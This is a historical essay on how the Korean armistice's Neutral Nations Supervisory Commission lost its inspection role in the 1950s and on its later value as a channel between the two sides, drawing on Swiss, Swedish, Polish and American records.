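Grafström's hundred sites would have raised *f*, but a host that knows where all the sites are can still use any crossing left out. The mobile teams existed to cover that gap, because a side planning to use a spur line would have had to allow for the chance that a team would turn up there.

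### How the southern ports froze

Inspections in the south began much better. Lidin wrote that the supervisors at first "had access to everything". According to a history by the Swedish armed forces' textbook centre, the southern side reported quickly and probably fairly. But Schön wrote that some 80 tons of goods arrived every day at Pusan alone, so the teams relied on the papers they received and made random checks.

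Even so, the checks constrained the UN Command. Its commander, General Hull, complained that the commission let a replacement combat aircraft into Korea only if it matched the old one in type, model, series and even sub-number. According to the American memorandum that passed on his complaint, published by the State Department, the Swiss and Swedish members supported this strict reading, possibly because they knew too little about combat aviation. Even if this reading was too strict, they could enforce it only because they had seen which aircraft were arriving.

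The south had unwatched routes too. Gottfried Weilenmann, a Swiss lieutenant on the commission, wrote that the UN Command could keep large stocks of unidentified munitions on several South Korean islands and on a Japanese island 55 kilometres south of the peninsula. He thought both sides had knowingly accepted ports that were of little use for inspection. The UN Command knew that teams would find nothing to inspect at Chongjin, Hungnam and Sinanju, and the northern side knew that Kangnung, in the south, had no international airport.

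On 14 April 1954, the day before General Lacey told the commission that it was paralyzed, the southern side introduced restrictions like those in the north. It stopped showing original documents and required the teams to apply before inspecting arriving troops or weapons. In Mueller-Lhotska's view, this ended the commission's independent role in the south as well, because from then on the commission depended on whatever information each side chose to supply.

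The Swedes and Swiss objected to the trend. In a letter of 7 May 1954, they said the teams should have the "widest latitude" to check all movements of material at the ports, according to a summary by Dodis (1954), the Swiss research centre for diplomatic documents. According to the summary of Dodis' *Verbatim Record of the 125th Plenary Meeting* (1954), the members had spent a meeting three days earlier on accusations that both sides were moving war material illicitly, and the Polish delegate had refused to sign a paper by the Swedish and Swiss generals.

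The commission then reduced its coverage. On 3 May 1955 it proposed to station teams at three ports on each side instead of five, with officers from two nations on each team instead of four, according to a letter listed by Dodis (1955). The reduction took effect that September. Sweden and Switzerland wanted a smaller mission, and there was so little to inspect at the ports that few people could have thought the change a great loss. But Grafström had said that effective control would need the opposite.

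Fritz Real, a Swiss diplomat, took over his country's delegation in February 1956 and saw the last months of inspection. In his final report, written that year and published as *Schlussbericht des Chefs der schweizerischen NNSC-Delegation, Minister Real* (2023), he found that the checks had become a formal routine and were visibly losing the element of surprise, which he considered indispensable.

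But Real thought the worst problem was in the south. There the UN Command's security measures had imposed what he called massive restrictions, mainly to avoid incidents between the inspectors and South Koreans, whose government was hostile to the commission. The UN Command had also handed much of the running of the inspected ports to South Korean military and civilian services. Real wrote that, as a result, inspection work in the southern ports had been frozen since 1954–55, which he thought could hardly be reconciled with the wording or purpose of the armistice.

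The UN Command proposed flying the officers over a site in a helicopter instead of letting a team inspect it on the ground. Real accepted that inspection from the air was compatible with the armistice in principle, but insisted that it be an exception and be effective in the particular case. An officer in a helicopter might count ships in a harbour but could hardly read the markings on a crate.

Real noticed that the Poles and Czechoslovaks rarely tried to exploit the contrast between north and south. They had an obvious opportunity, since the side that accused the north of obstructing inspections was now severely restricting them itself. He attributed their restraint to a wish to preserve the commission whatever the sacrifice, which fits the instructions Zhou Enlai had given in August 1954. A loud complaint about the south might have given the Americans another reason to close the commission.

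Real is a good witness on this point, because the UN Command had nominated Switzerland and he had little to gain from criticising the Command. His account is also hard to reconcile with the UN Command's own. General Robert Gard, its senior member on the Military Armistice Commission, announced the suspension of inspections on 31 May 1956 and said the Command had "fully cooperated in the inspections" in its territory. Real had been about to raise the southern restrictions with the UN Command when the suspension made doing so pointless.

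### What each side declared

Because its inspectors could see so little, the commission depended on the two sides' declarations, which were very unequal. According to Jonsson, the northern side reported no troop rotations until 8 October 1953, more than two months after the armistice, and then only minor ones. Its first reports on war material came in November and concerned insignificant spare parts, which may not have fallen under paragraph 13(d).

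According to Jonsson's 2006 article, Gard said in his statement of 31 May 1956 that the northern side had submitted 162 combat-material reports and the UN Command 1,969 in the same period, a ratio of about one to twelve. Gard added that the northern reports still left out aircraft entirely.

It is unclear what period Gard meant. Jonsson starts the count in June 1955 but describes that as the date the armistice took effect, which was July 1953. The State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in Korea* (1956) summarizes the statement without figures, so it doesn't settle the question. If Gard was counting from the start of the armistice, the northern side filed about five reports a month and the UN Command about 58. If he was counting from June 1955, the figures are about 14 and 164, which gives the same ratio.

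That ratio mostly reflects the volume of paperwork rather than cheating. The UN Command supplied a large modern army by sea and may have had many more shipments to report. Its reports were not complete either. State Department officials noted that the UN Command had admitted early in 1956 that its records of destroyed and worn-out equipment from shortly after the armistice contained inaccuracies. Its right to import replacements depended on those records.

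The absence of aircraft from the northern reports is harder to explain innocently. The UN Command claimed that the northern side had brought in 400 to 500 aircraft, a figure repeated in British cinemas by a newsreel commentary that Learning on Screen catalogues as *Korea*. The South Korean government, relying on defectors, spoke of 300 MiGs. If the northern side had imported none, it would have had to keep its air force flying for almost three years without replacements from abroad.

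None of this evidence came from the commission's ports. In February 1955 General Leslie Carter of the UN Command told the Military Armistice Commission that radar had followed attacking jets from take-off until they landed at a base in North Korea. The N.Z. Press Association's *Communists Charged With Korea Truce Breach* reported that he called this proof that the jets had come in illegally. The radar proved that the jets were based in the north but could not show when they had arrived, and aircraft that had been there since the war were legal.

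American intelligence had the same trouble with dates. A declassified CIA paper contains a report, apparently from a defector, that the northern side had moved about 200 crated aircraft into the country before the armistice, 100 of them MiG-15s, and more in August. The earlier aircraft would have been legal and the later ones illegal, but they would have looked the same on an airfield. An inspector could have told them apart only by watching them arrive or by reading records like the flight log the northern side withheld at Uiju.

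### Whether the members or the hosts kept the teams out

Critics of the commission's membership reply that its own members did much to limit access. The Polish and Czechoslovak members voted against sending out mobile teams, and at the ports they accepted a stationmaster's word about what a wagon held instead of looking inside. An impartial team would at least have asked for the wagon to be opened and reported any refusal.

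The governments that had fought under the UN Command used both explanations together. The note that Britain delivered for them in Beijing on 28 May 1956 accused the northern side of bringing in men and supplies through undeclared points of entry, and the Czechoslovak and Polish members of preventing any investigation of these charges. A British minister repeated to Parliament on 4 June that reinforcements had come in unreported through other ports, according to Hansard (1956).

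One can roughly estimate how much the blocked votes reduced the chance of catching illicit shipments. Suppose that every such shipment avoided the ports, so port inspectors could not have found any, and that mobile teams free to travel would have had a 1% chance of catching each one. The teams would then have had an 18% chance of catching at least one of 20 shipments, and a 63% chance of catching at least one of 100. By blocking the teams, the two members reduced that chance to zero. The 1% figure is invented, though, and may be too high, given how little the hosts let the team examine at Uiju.

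The south offers the clearest comparison because the Poles and Czechoslovaks wanted more inspection there. In the first months, when the UN Command showed its documents, the same divided commission learned a good deal about what was arriving, though its members still disagreed about what the facts meant. The work stopped after the southern side withdrew the documents and then ground access, and Real does not mention a tied vote as the cause. A host's restrictions alone can therefore make port inspection fail.

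The north in 1956 is a weaker example of the same pattern. By then the Poles and Czechoslovaks were demanding that teams inspect every announced transport on the spot. Real suspected that they wanted material to show that northern inspections were more effective than southern ones, where teams often checked only the paperwork for small shipments. He told the Swiss in the north to do the same, and the Poles and Czechoslovaks eventually gave in. He also observed that the American accusations against the two delegations mostly concerned events between 1953 and the summer of 1955. Yet nothing in his report suggests that the teams learned more after the obstruction eased, when they were carefully inspecting trains that the northern side had chosen to announce.

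The record includes no period when the northern side opened its railways and two members of the commission still tried to keep the teams away, so nobody can say whether partisan members could have wrecked the inspections if the host had been willing. The effects of restricted access and partisan members in the north are also hard to separate, because the Chinese and North Korean command decided what the teams could see and its officers told the Czechoslovak and Polish delegates what line to take.

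The explanations imply different remedies. A majority could have overcome the tied votes, but it could not have produced the missing evidence. Real made this point when he considered whether northern violations had justified the UN Command in suspending inspections. He wrote that ruling on that was outside the commission's powers, and that it probably could not have reached a firm conclusion anyway with the evidence it had.

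## The view that the commission failed because the parties stopped wanting the limits

Jonsson's 2006 article, which quotes many of these critics and inspectors, concludes more simply that the inspections ended so soon because the two sides observed the armistice when it served their interests, whatever its text required. On this view, verification lasts only while both sides would rather keep the limits than rearm, and it matters little who does the checking. An army that wants new weapons badly enough will shut its ports to inspectors, even if the commission has a fifth member or a hundred more inspection sites.

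Cause and effect are hard to separate here. The UN Command may have turned against the limits because nobody could check whether the northern side was keeping them. Or it may have wanted new weapons anyway and used the failed inspections as an excuse. American officials argued about this in writing from 1954 to 1957, so historians can trace the southern side's motives fairly well. They have little evidence of the northern side's motives beyond its public statements, the Czech minutes and the reports of its enemies' intelligence services.

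### Sweden and Switzerland ask whether to end the mission

On 14 April 1954 the Swedish and Swiss envoys in Washington delivered separate but coordinated memoranda, which *The Acting Secretary of State to the Embassy in Korea* (Smith, 1954) summarised. Sweden had joined the commission expecting a political conference on Korea to end its task soon. It now believed that the commission could not enforce the limits on military strength, and said that Sweden would have to reconsider its participation unless there was an early settlement or the commission was dissolved. Switzerland asked the two sides to consider ending the commission's work, and suggested that the Geneva conference, which opened later that month, might take up the question. American officials answered that the Swedish and Swiss presence in North Korea deterred worse violations.

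General Hull, the UN commander, disagreed. *Behind the Storm*, Hyun's 2015 study of American defence policy in Korea, reports that Hull told the Joint Chiefs of Staff in January 1954 that the inspections had achieved nothing useful and had put his own side at a disadvantage. He said Polish and Czechoslovak officers were collecting a "wealth of information" in the south. On 16 April he added that dissolving the commission would have "virtually no effect" on the armistice. The officials who praised the Swedes and Swiss were talking to Swedish and Swiss diplomats and had reason to be polite, but neither they nor Hull had evidence of how the northern side would behave without the commission.

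The Geneva conference ended its talks on Korea in June without a settlement, so limits that the negotiators had written as a stopgap could now last indefinitely. Two days later the American ambassador in Seoul asked Washington to re-examine the long-term effects of the armistice terms and urged it to end the commission early by getting the Swedes and Swiss to withdraw.

### South Korea's campaign

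South Korea's government had never wanted the limits. On 30 July 1954 its chief of military police, Won Yongduk, called on the Poles and Czechoslovaks to leave the country immediately. President Syngman Rhee, who was visiting Washington, promised Secretary of State John Foster Dulles that he would stop Won.

The violence began anyway. Hyun records that about 200 demonstrators tried to enter the inspection team's quarters at Inchon the next day, and that American military police held them back. Someone fired four shots into the team's mess hall at Pusan. A day later attackers threw three home-made bombs into the compound at Kunsan, one of which exploded. South Korean ministers accused the Poles and Czechoslovaks of photographing ports and landing beaches from American helicopters. In November Won issued a second ultimatum and told an American officer that he wanted to stir up the public and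 speed the teams' departure. American analysts worried that the UN Command might find itself "protecting the Communists at the possible expense of Korean lives".

The crowds returned on 5 August 1955, gathering at all five southern ports of entry. The next day, police and soldiers in civilian clothes joined them at four of the ports. Rhee put off a deadline of 13 August for the Poles and Czechoslovaks to leave, but refused to call off the demonstrations, saying the public demanded them. They went on until December, when a visiting American congressman, Clement Zablocki, persuaded him to suspend them for three months.

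The campaign supports Jonsson's view more than it supports the complaints about membership or access. South Korea accused the Poles and Czechoslovaks of seeing too much, so better inspections in the south would have given it more to object to. Washington was under pressure from its ally, but Rhee stopped the crowds when an American asked him to, and some American generals welcomed the pressure.

### The proposal of 31 January 1955

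On 31 January 1955 Hull proposed abolishing the commission and cancelling paragraphs 13(c) and 13(d). Jonsson writes that Hull wanted the United States to act alone if the fifteen other governments that had sent forces to the UN Command disagreed. Hull cited the obstruction in the north, the arrival of modern weapons there in breach of the armistice, and the South Koreans' growing hostility to the Communist members.

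The Defense and State Departments replied on 5 February in a joint message, though they disagreed. The Defense Department fully supported Hull. The State Department called unilateral action politically and legally undesirable, because the United States had signed the armistice as an agent of the UN after consulting the fifteen governments. It accepted that northern violations might justify a remedy, but said any remedy required the same consultation. The message, published as the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of the Army to the Commander in Chief* (1955), also asked Hull for a fully documented case on northern violations that Washington could make public. It reminded him that he could already move the inspectors to the demilitarized zone if they were in danger, so South Korean threats offered a way to remove them without cancelling anything.

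Before the end of February, the sixteen allied governments, including the United States, agreed to take the two questions separately, dealing with the inspectors first while building a public case about weapons. Hull had asked to be free of the limits themselves a year and a half after the armistice, when the commission still had teams at all ten ports.

### The suspension of 1956

Negotiations over how many inspectors to keep continued for another year. In January 1956 the Chinese and Poles offered to keep one team on each side, while Sweden wanted every team moved to the demilitarized zone. On 9 April Beijing sent the British government a note that put a conference on troop withdrawal and Korean unification ahead of any settlement about the commission. In *Memorandum From the Assistant Secretary of State for Far Eastern Affairs*, Robertson interpreted the note as a delaying move and told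 Dulles that the UN Command now had to remove the Czechoslovak and Polish inspectors on its own authority.

The sixteen governments agreed on 25 May to a sequence of steps, which Dulles (1956) set out for American embassies in *Circular Telegram From the Department of State to Certain Diplomatic Missions*. Britain would reject the Chinese proposal. The UN Command would then announce a provisional suspension of the commission's work in the south for as long as the northern side remained in default. The governments would meet to discuss the northern reaction before the teams left.

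The plan went wrong at the first step, when the British note of 28 May stated by mistake that the sixteen supported a Swedish proposal to withdraw the teams but keep the right to send them out from the demilitarized zone. The UN Command announced its suspension on 31 May, and on 4 June the northern side accepted the Swedish proposal. According to Hyun, the British government now thought this the "most satisfactory outcome" and asked the Americans to wait. France and the Netherlands were inclined to agree. The United States went ahead on 9 June. The UN Command gave the commission's secretariat four hours to act, and sixteen people left the southern ports. The northern teams followed, and all were at Panmunjom by 12 June.

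By then both sides could accept an end to fixed inspections and disagreed only over special inspections, which the UN Command had demanded in 1953 and the northern side had blocked. Now the northern side wanted to keep the right to special inspections and the UN Command did not. The UN Command may simply have learned that its requests did not lead to inspections. But keeping the right on paper would have done it little harm, unless it expected to have something in the south that it did not want inspected.

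Charles Runyon, a State Department lawyer, thought his government had thrown away an agreement. In June 1956 he blamed American inflexibility and complained of the Defense Department's "penchant for defying the law and the sensibilities of our allies" (*Memorandum From Charles Runyon of the Office of the Assistant Legal Adviser*).

### New weapons for the south

Paragraph 13(d) was still in force, and the UN Command had promised that its suspension covered only the commission. The American armed forces struggled to follow the paragraph's piece-for-piece rule, because by 1956 American factories no longer made many of the 1953 models. The State and Defense Departments agreed to interpret the rule so that a newer fighter could replace an old one if it filled the same role.

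Two weapons did not fit, the Honest John rocket and the 280 mm gun. Both could fire conventional or nuclear ammunition. The Eisenhower administration was relying on nuclear weapons to hold down the cost of defence, and Admiral Radford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, argued that these weapons would make the commitment to Korea cheaper. Hyun found that in October 1956 military intelligence told the Joint Chiefs it had no evidence of atomic warheads or atomic ground launchers in North Korea. The Joint Chiefs still asked for an atomic capability, arguing that the northern side had aircraft able to carry atomic bombs and might bring in launchers at short notice.

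In January 1956 the State Department's legal adviser, Phleger, warned in *Memorandum From the Legal Adviser (Phleger) to the Assistant Secretary of State* (1956) that nuclear weapons in Korea would have very great political and legal repercussions. On 28 November he told the Defense Department's lawyers that the two weapons would violate 13(d), because they would upset the balance and nobody could show that the northern side had brought in anything similar. The lawyers answered that a gun without atomic warheads was only potentially an atomic weapon. Records of the meeting conflict. In the State Department's *Memorandum of a Conversation, Washington, November 28, 1956* (1956), Phleger calls the weapons a violation, but in a Defense lawyer's note he raises no legal objection and treats the matter as pure policy.

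Other officials doubted that there was an emergency. In *Memorandum From the Director of the Office of Northeast Asian Affairs*, written that same month, Parsons called 13(d) the most important part of the armistice after the ceasefire itself. Parsons argued that suspending it would let the northern side legally bring in any amount of equipment without reporting it. Suspension would make sense only if the northern side were building up sharply, which it was not.

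At the National Security Council on 31 January 1957, Admiral Burke said the balance was moving towards North Korea but the change was not yet significant. The State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 311th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1957) records him adding that if the United States broke the armistice, better weapons would let it keep fewer troops in Korea. Burke came close to stating Jonsson's view directly, because he thought the military threat was still modest and was weighing the armistice against a saving in manpower.

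The decision took another five months. Dulles wanted publishable evidence of northern violations, and President Eisenhower wanted to consult allies first. On 21 June 1957 General Litzenberg told the Military Armistice Commission that the UN Command no longer considered itself bound by 13(d). According to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the meeting, he said this would last until the military balance returned and the northern side showed it was willing to comply. The northern delegate accused the Americans of turning South Korea into "an American base of atomic warfare". On the same day the United States announced a large withdrawal of its forces from Japan. Tactical nuclear weapons reached South Korea in early 1958.

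The published American record has important gaps. According to the preface to the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1955-1957* (1993), many of the passages withheld from the volume concern the introduction of modern weapons into Korea. The published documents may therefore understate how early, or how firmly, American officials had settled on nuclear weapons.

### Whether the armistice allowed a side to stop

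Paragraph 62 kept the whole armistice in force, and paragraph 61 required both commanders to agree to any amendment. Jonsson concludes that the UN Command broke both in 1956, because the northern side had not agreed to the suspension or to any new text. The same objection applies to the UN Command's suspension of paragraph 13(d) in 1957.

The United States answered that the suspension did not amend the armistice. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the UN Command's August 1956 report to the UN quotes the report's description of the suspension as a "remedial step" by one party to a contract when the other has failed to comply. On this argument, paragraphs 61 and 62 would reward the violator if the northern side ignored its obligations while the southern side kept to its own.

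That is a reasonable principle, but applying it requires someone to decide who is in default. The Military Armistice Commission was evenly split and could not decide, and the NNSC had no power to. The UN Command therefore decided the question itself, although it was a party to the dispute. The northern side could have used the same argument, since the southern side had restricted the teams at its ports from April 1954.

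Runyon and Phleger also disagreed about how far the United States could go in response to northern breaches. Runyon accepted that the breaches justified suspending some obligations, but warned that the United States would itself violate the armistice if it went well beyond what they warranted. Phleger thought they entitled the United States to suspend or even terminate the agreement, but the northern side would then be free of it too. Without a starting count of weapons, nobody could tell whether the balance had been restored, as Litzenberg's condition required, and the armistice gave nobody the job of certifying a balance.

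Outside bodies might have ruled on it. Runyon mentioned asking the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion, as the Defense Department's own lawyers had once suggested doing about the commission, but he saw an excellent chance that the court would criticise the United States. According to a United Nations record, the Indian delegate, Menon, argued that a General Assembly committee could not examine the commission's work because under the armistice the commission answered only to the Military Armistice Commission.

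### What the northern side had done, and who could confirm it

American intelligence believed that the northern side broke 13(d) on the first night. Before the ceasefire, nearly all its aircraft were in Manchuria. Hyun writes that scores of them flew across the Yalu as soon as UN air operations stopped on 27 July 1953, to airfields that earlier photographs had shown empty, and that eighty crated MiG fighters reached Uiju on 2 August. By the end of the year, Washington counted 270 aircraft based in North Korea.

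An American estimate of March 1957, released by the National Security Archive (1957), listed 310 jet fighters, 70 jet ground-attack aircraft and 75 jet light bombers in the North Korean air force. It also showed that Chinese troops in the country had fallen from 872,000 in 1953 to 291,000, while North Korean troops had risen from 281,000 to 350,000. The northern side had about half a million fewer men than at the armistice but had built up its air force, so whether the military balance had tipped depended on how one compared jets with infantry divisions.

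The northern side denied importing anything. It could also point to the mutual defence treaty that Washington and Seoul signed on 1 October 1953. Jonsson thinks the treaty was hard to reconcile with American complaints about rearmament, since it allowed American troops to stay indefinitely. If American intelligence was right about the aircraft, however, the northern side never wanted the limits for its own aircraft, so it did not stop wanting them between 1953 and 1957. It still had good reason to want the UN Command to keep to them.

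In March 1955 the United States made four charges public. The commission's Swedish and Swiss members could confirm only part of the case:

| American charge | Whether the Swedes and Swiss could confirm it |
|---|---|
| The northern side had reported almost nothing: 11 reports, against more than 7,000 from the UN Command | Yes as to the numbers, since the commission received both sides' reports |
| It had kept the inspectors from moving freely | Yes, from their own experience |
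| It had illegally brought in aircraft at Uiju in October 1953 | No, because their team never saw the flight log |
| It had illegally brought in aircraft by February 1955 | No, because the proof was American radar |

The neutrals could therefore confirm the obstruction but not the weapons. The count of reports also became outdated, because most of the 162 reports that the UN Command credited to the northern side in May 1956 must have come after the charge.

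Some American officials feared that an open discussion of 13(d) would expose their intelligence sources. According to the State Department's *Record of a Meeting, Department of State, Washington, January 18, 1957* (1957), Phleger and Robertson agreed that the northern side had violated the armistice, but the evidence that convinced their own government was not in a form that would convince the Swedes and Swiss. A working commission should have been able to turn one side's secret intelligence into a finding that other governments would believe, but this one could rule neither on the alleged violations nor on the American suspension that followed.

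### Iklé on what follows detection

Fred Iklé, who later criticized the commission's neutrality, raised the wider problem in a January 1961 *Foreign Affairs* article, *After Detection—What?* Negotiators were then trying to design a nuclear test ban and were preoccupied with how to catch cheating. *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) sets out Iklé's argument that detection deters a government only if it expects a response that leaves it worse off. A violator confident that it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction" will cheat even if it is sure that inspectors will catch it.

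Iklé doubted that the injured state would usually respond to a violation. It may have other policies that it does not want to put at risk, and people around the world soon forget violations. Economic and political sanctions would work better on cautious violators than on bold ones. He distinguished military measures that only restore the earlier balance from those that punish. Restoring the balance is a weak deterrent, because a violator gains if he gets away with it and is no worse off than before if he is caught.

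The logic is easy to put in symbols. Let *G* be the gain from cheating, and let *q* be the chance that the other side both detects the violation and responds. If the response only cancels the gain, cheating is worth (1 − *q*)*G* on average, which is never less than zero. If the response also imposes a loss *L*, cheating is worth

(1 − *q*)*G* − *qL*

and it stops paying only when *L* is greater than *G*(1 − *q*)/*q*. With an even chance of a response, the loss must exceed the gain. With a one-in-ten chance, it must exceed nine times the gain. Perfect detection followed by a response one time in ten deters no better than one-in-ten detection followed by a certain response.

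Korea fits much of this. American intelligence thought it had detected violations within days, yet the UN Command took almost four years to respond by dropping 13(d). Fear of offending allies, legal doubts and a lack of publishable proof all slowed it, and in late 1955 it held back because the UN General Assembly was in session. The commission also caused some of the delay, as Iklé later complained, because Washington spent two years trying to get the Swedes and Swiss to withdraw. But the other obstacles would have existed without the commission.

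The eventual response was a poor deterrent for a reason missing from Iklé's argument. Litzenberg described it as restoring a balance, but it brought in nuclear-capable weapons of a kind that nobody had found in the north, so in effect it imposed a loss on the northern side. Such a loss deters violations only if compliance would prevent it. The American armed forces also wanted the weapons to save money and men, so the northern side had little reason to think that honest reporting would have kept the weapons out.

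American officials discussed whether Korea might affect other negotiations. At a meeting four days before Litzenberg's announcement, one participant said the United States had been "burnt over in Korea", according to the State Department's *Record of a Meeting, Department of State, Washington, June 17, 1957* (1957). He thought the step would advertise a mistake that the United States did not want to repeat at the disarmament talks in London. Robertson did not think the talks would suffer.

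Brad Roberts, an American defence analyst, asked in 2001 whether Iklé's pessimism still held. By then the United States had joined more than thirty arms-control measures, several of which had standing bodies to investigate complaints. The Security Council had become the last resort for disputes over nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, whereas the Korean commission had reported only to the two armies it monitored. Roberts also cited the American negotiator Robert Gallucci, who credited sanctions with helping bring North Korea to a nuclear agreement in the 1990s.

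Roberts was still cautious. He found few cases in which anyone had restored compliance without a change of regime, and concluded that "the problem itself has changed hardly at all". States that a violation does not threaten rarely want to take on the burden of punishing it. Even American allies had come to distrust American evidence after weak claims about Soviet chemical weapons in the 1980s and a Sudanese factory in the 1990s. But Roberts suspected that some found it easier to dispute the evidence than to act on it.

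He had some hope because the worst violators of his day, Iraq and North Korea, were isolated, and the permanent members of the Security Council broadly agreed about the treaties. In Korea in the 1950s, one accused party, the United States, had a veto in the Council, and the others, China and North Korea, could count on the Soviet Union's veto.

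## The view that the commission was useful after its inspections ended

The commission kept meeting for decades after its inspectors left the ports. From the middle of 1957 the UN Command reported only its troop movements, while the northern side continued to report both troops and weapons. Major General Arne Hallström, who led the Swedish delegation in 1964, thought the reports had no real value because nobody could check them. Jonsson argues that the commission still helped to keep the armistice because its presence steadied both armies and its members could cross the demarcation line and talk to each side. If he is right, outside states can help keep an armistice even when they can't verify compliance.

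### Officers who changed their minds

The southern side became friendlier to the commission within weeks of dropping paragraph 13(d). In July 1957 the chief of the South Korean army invited the Swedish and Swiss delegations to dinner in Seoul. Until then the Swedes had hardly met any South Korean officers. In December *The Korean Republic*, a newspaper that expressed President Rhee's views, ran an editorial about the two delegations titled "Friends of Freedom". The Poles and Czechoslovaks got no such welcome, and did not visit South Korea outside the demilitarized zone until the 1980s.

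Brigadier-General Sven Tilly, who led the Swedish delegation in 1957–58, reported that Northern officers had told him privately several times that the commission was the only obstacle to a new war. According to Tilly, UN Command officers thought much the same but credited only the Swedes and Swiss. Tilly's predecessor, Colonel Wigforss, thought the commission would restrain an attacker, who would know that its camp lay where the first fighting would break out.

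The commission's own members disagreed about its worth. On 1 August 1958, at its fifth anniversary celebration, the Polish chairman praised its "significant contribution" to reducing tension in the Far East. The Swiss delegate questioned why it should exist, since its functions had shrunk to a symbolic presence. In a 2006 article, Jonsson finds truth in both views but treats the officers' favourable opinions as a sign that the commission was helping to secure peace.

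The praise from both armies is weak evidence that the commission was still useful, because both had other reasons to speak well of it once it could no longer catch violations. Jonsson himself says the South changed its mind because the commission no longer stood in the way of new weapons. The southern side also feared that closing it would give the North a propaganda victory, and Wigforss suspected that the northern side liked it as a platform for propaganda.

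### Talking to both sides

Jonsson makes a stronger case that the commission was useful for contact between the two sides. In the 1960s its members were the only people who could regularly cross the line and keep up friendly relations on both sides of it. According to Major General Bennedich, who led the Swedish delegation in 1965–66, officers of the two armies met only in official sessions of the Military Armistice Commission.

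The members sometimes used this access to settle quarrels. In April 1965 the UN Command's senior officer accused the northern side of preventing the commission from doing its work, which alarmed the Czechoslovak and Polish members. The Swedish member put them in touch with the American general, and the matter disappeared from the agenda. This was a small success, and the quarrel was about the commission itself.

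The commission still split by pair on questions that mattered to the two armies. In November 1971 the northern side asked it to forward a letter accusing the UN Command of rearming South Korea. The vote was two to two, so the commission did not forward the letter. In late 1974 the Czechoslovak and Polish members wanted to write that American nuclear weapons in the South threatened peace and should be removed, and the vote was again two to two. Jonsson credits the commission with staying neutral on such questions, but it did so largely because each pair could block the other.

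### The *Pueblo* crisis

The best evidence for the commission's usefulness comes from 1968. On 21 January North Korean commandos sent to kill President Park Chung Hee came within about 800 metres of the presidential mansion in Seoul. Two days later North Korean patrol boats seized the USS *Pueblo*, an American intelligence ship, with 83 men aboard, one of whom died of his wounds. The United States insisted that the ship had been in international waters and sent the aircraft carrier *Enterprise* towards Korea.

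The usual channels produced little. The two sides traded accusations in the Military Armistice Commission on 24 January. Washington asked Moscow to put pressure on North Korea, but Moscow declined. The UN Security Council met on 26 January without result.

That day the head of the Swedish delegation, Major General Gunnar Smedmark, spoke to his Swiss colleague, Major General Pierre Barbey. Both thought the Americans were serious and that the North Koreans needed to understand this. The Czechoslovak and Polish members then contacted Major General Pak Chung Kuk, the senior northern officer on the Military Armistice Commission. Pak's American counterpart, Rear Admiral John Smith, also asked the supervisory commission's members to find out the names of the dead and wounded.

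On 27 January the Czechoslovak and Polish members reported that North Korea would negotiate if the Americans stopped "shaking fists", but wanted to deal with them directly, without the commission. Two days later the Swedes and Swiss told Smith that the time was right, and Smith declared the same day that the UN Command was willing. Smith and Pak held their first private meeting on 2 February in the commission's conference room. The participants kept secret the commission's part in arranging it.

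Most of this account comes from a report by the Swedish delegation, which had an interest in showing that its work mattered. The historian Margaret Gnoinska, who used Polish archives for her chapter in Hays and Polišenská's volume, supports the account's main point. She found that the Polish member, General Wacław Czyżewski, apparently served as a back channel that helped bring Smith and Pak together.

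But Gnoinska also shows that the members could do little more. Poland and Czechoslovakia turned down American requests to mediate because North Korea wanted no mediator and they did not want to upset it. The Poles had no influence over what the North Koreans did. In February, with Pak's support, the Czechoslovak and Polish members suggested exchanging the crew for "South Korean patriots" held in southern prisons. The Swedes and Swiss passed this on without comment, and the Americans called it "quite impossible".

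North Korea released the crew at Panmunjom on 23 December, after 29 private meetings. To free them, Major General Gilbert Woodward, Smith's successor, signed an apology that the North Koreans had written, after reading out a statement that disowned it. The commission had helped start the talks in the first ten days, and the two governments did the bargaining for the next eleven months.

The commission's members may not have been essential even at the start. North Korea wanted direct talks with the United States, which would raise its standing, and both armies kept duty officers at Panmunjom who could have delivered the offer. The commission may still have saved time while American warships and aircraft were gathering around Korea.

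Jonsson also credits the commission with calming two later crises at Panmunjom. In 1976, North Korean guards killed two American officers in a dispute over cutting a tree. In 1984, a gunfight broke out between guards after a Soviet citizen ran across the line.

### Did it help, or only survive?

The commission's survival doesn't show that it was useful. Gnoinska explains that neither camp wanted the world to blame it for closing a peace body, and that closing it would have meant amending the armistice. The commission also cost little to keep, since by the spring of 1970 the Swedish delegation had only seven men, down from 75 in 1953.

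The most direct proof that the commission helped would be a record of a commander who held back because neutral officers were watching. North Korea could have such a record, but its archives are closed to historians. The next best evidence would be a message sent through the commission that changed what a government did and could not have reached it any other way. The *Pueblo* contacts come closest, because the message got through and talks followed, but there were other ways to send it.

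Comparing periods is another way to test whether the commission's contacts held violence down. The commission had full access to both sides in the late 1960s, when violence along the line was so bad that some writers call 1967–69 the Second Korean War. In May 1995 North Korea stopped the commission's members from crossing the line, so violence should have risen afterwards if their contacts had been restraining it. Jonsson judges that the conflict in the 1990s was about as intense as in the 1950s and 1970s, worse than in the 1980s and milder than in the 1960s. North Korea's nuclear programme and its withdrawal from the Military Armistice Commission also raised tension in the 1990s, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of losing the contacts.

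It does count against what the northern officers told Tilly. If the commission had been the only obstacle to a new war, war should have become much more likely once North Korea stopped dealing with it, but more than thirty years later the war has not resumed. Jonsson attributes the long truce mainly to a "balance of fear" between two large armies, one of them backed by American troops. In that explanation, the commission has a modest part as an occasional messenger, which is about as much as the evidence supports.

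### North Korea removes the Czechs and the Poles

The commission's access to the North depended on Poland and Czechoslovakia, the two members that the northern side trusted. Communist rule ended in both countries in 1989, and their officers increasingly disagreed with North Korea. In August 1992 North Korea limited their visits to Pyongyang to one member from each delegation for one night a month.

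Czechoslovakia split into two states on 1 January 1993, and the Czech Republic offered to take over its seat on the commission. The UN Command, the commission and even China accepted the offer. North Korea replied that Czechoslovakia had disappeared without a successor, and that only the northern side could choose a new member. Its representative had suggested Finland or Cuba, but North Korea never nominated a replacement.

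North Korea forced the Czech delegation out. In the second half of January it interrupted the supply of food, water and electricity to the delegation's camp, and on 26 January it gave the Czechs 30 days to leave. The Czech government expelled 13 North Korean diplomats in protest. The delegation lowered its flag at Panmunjom on 3 April and left the country a week later.

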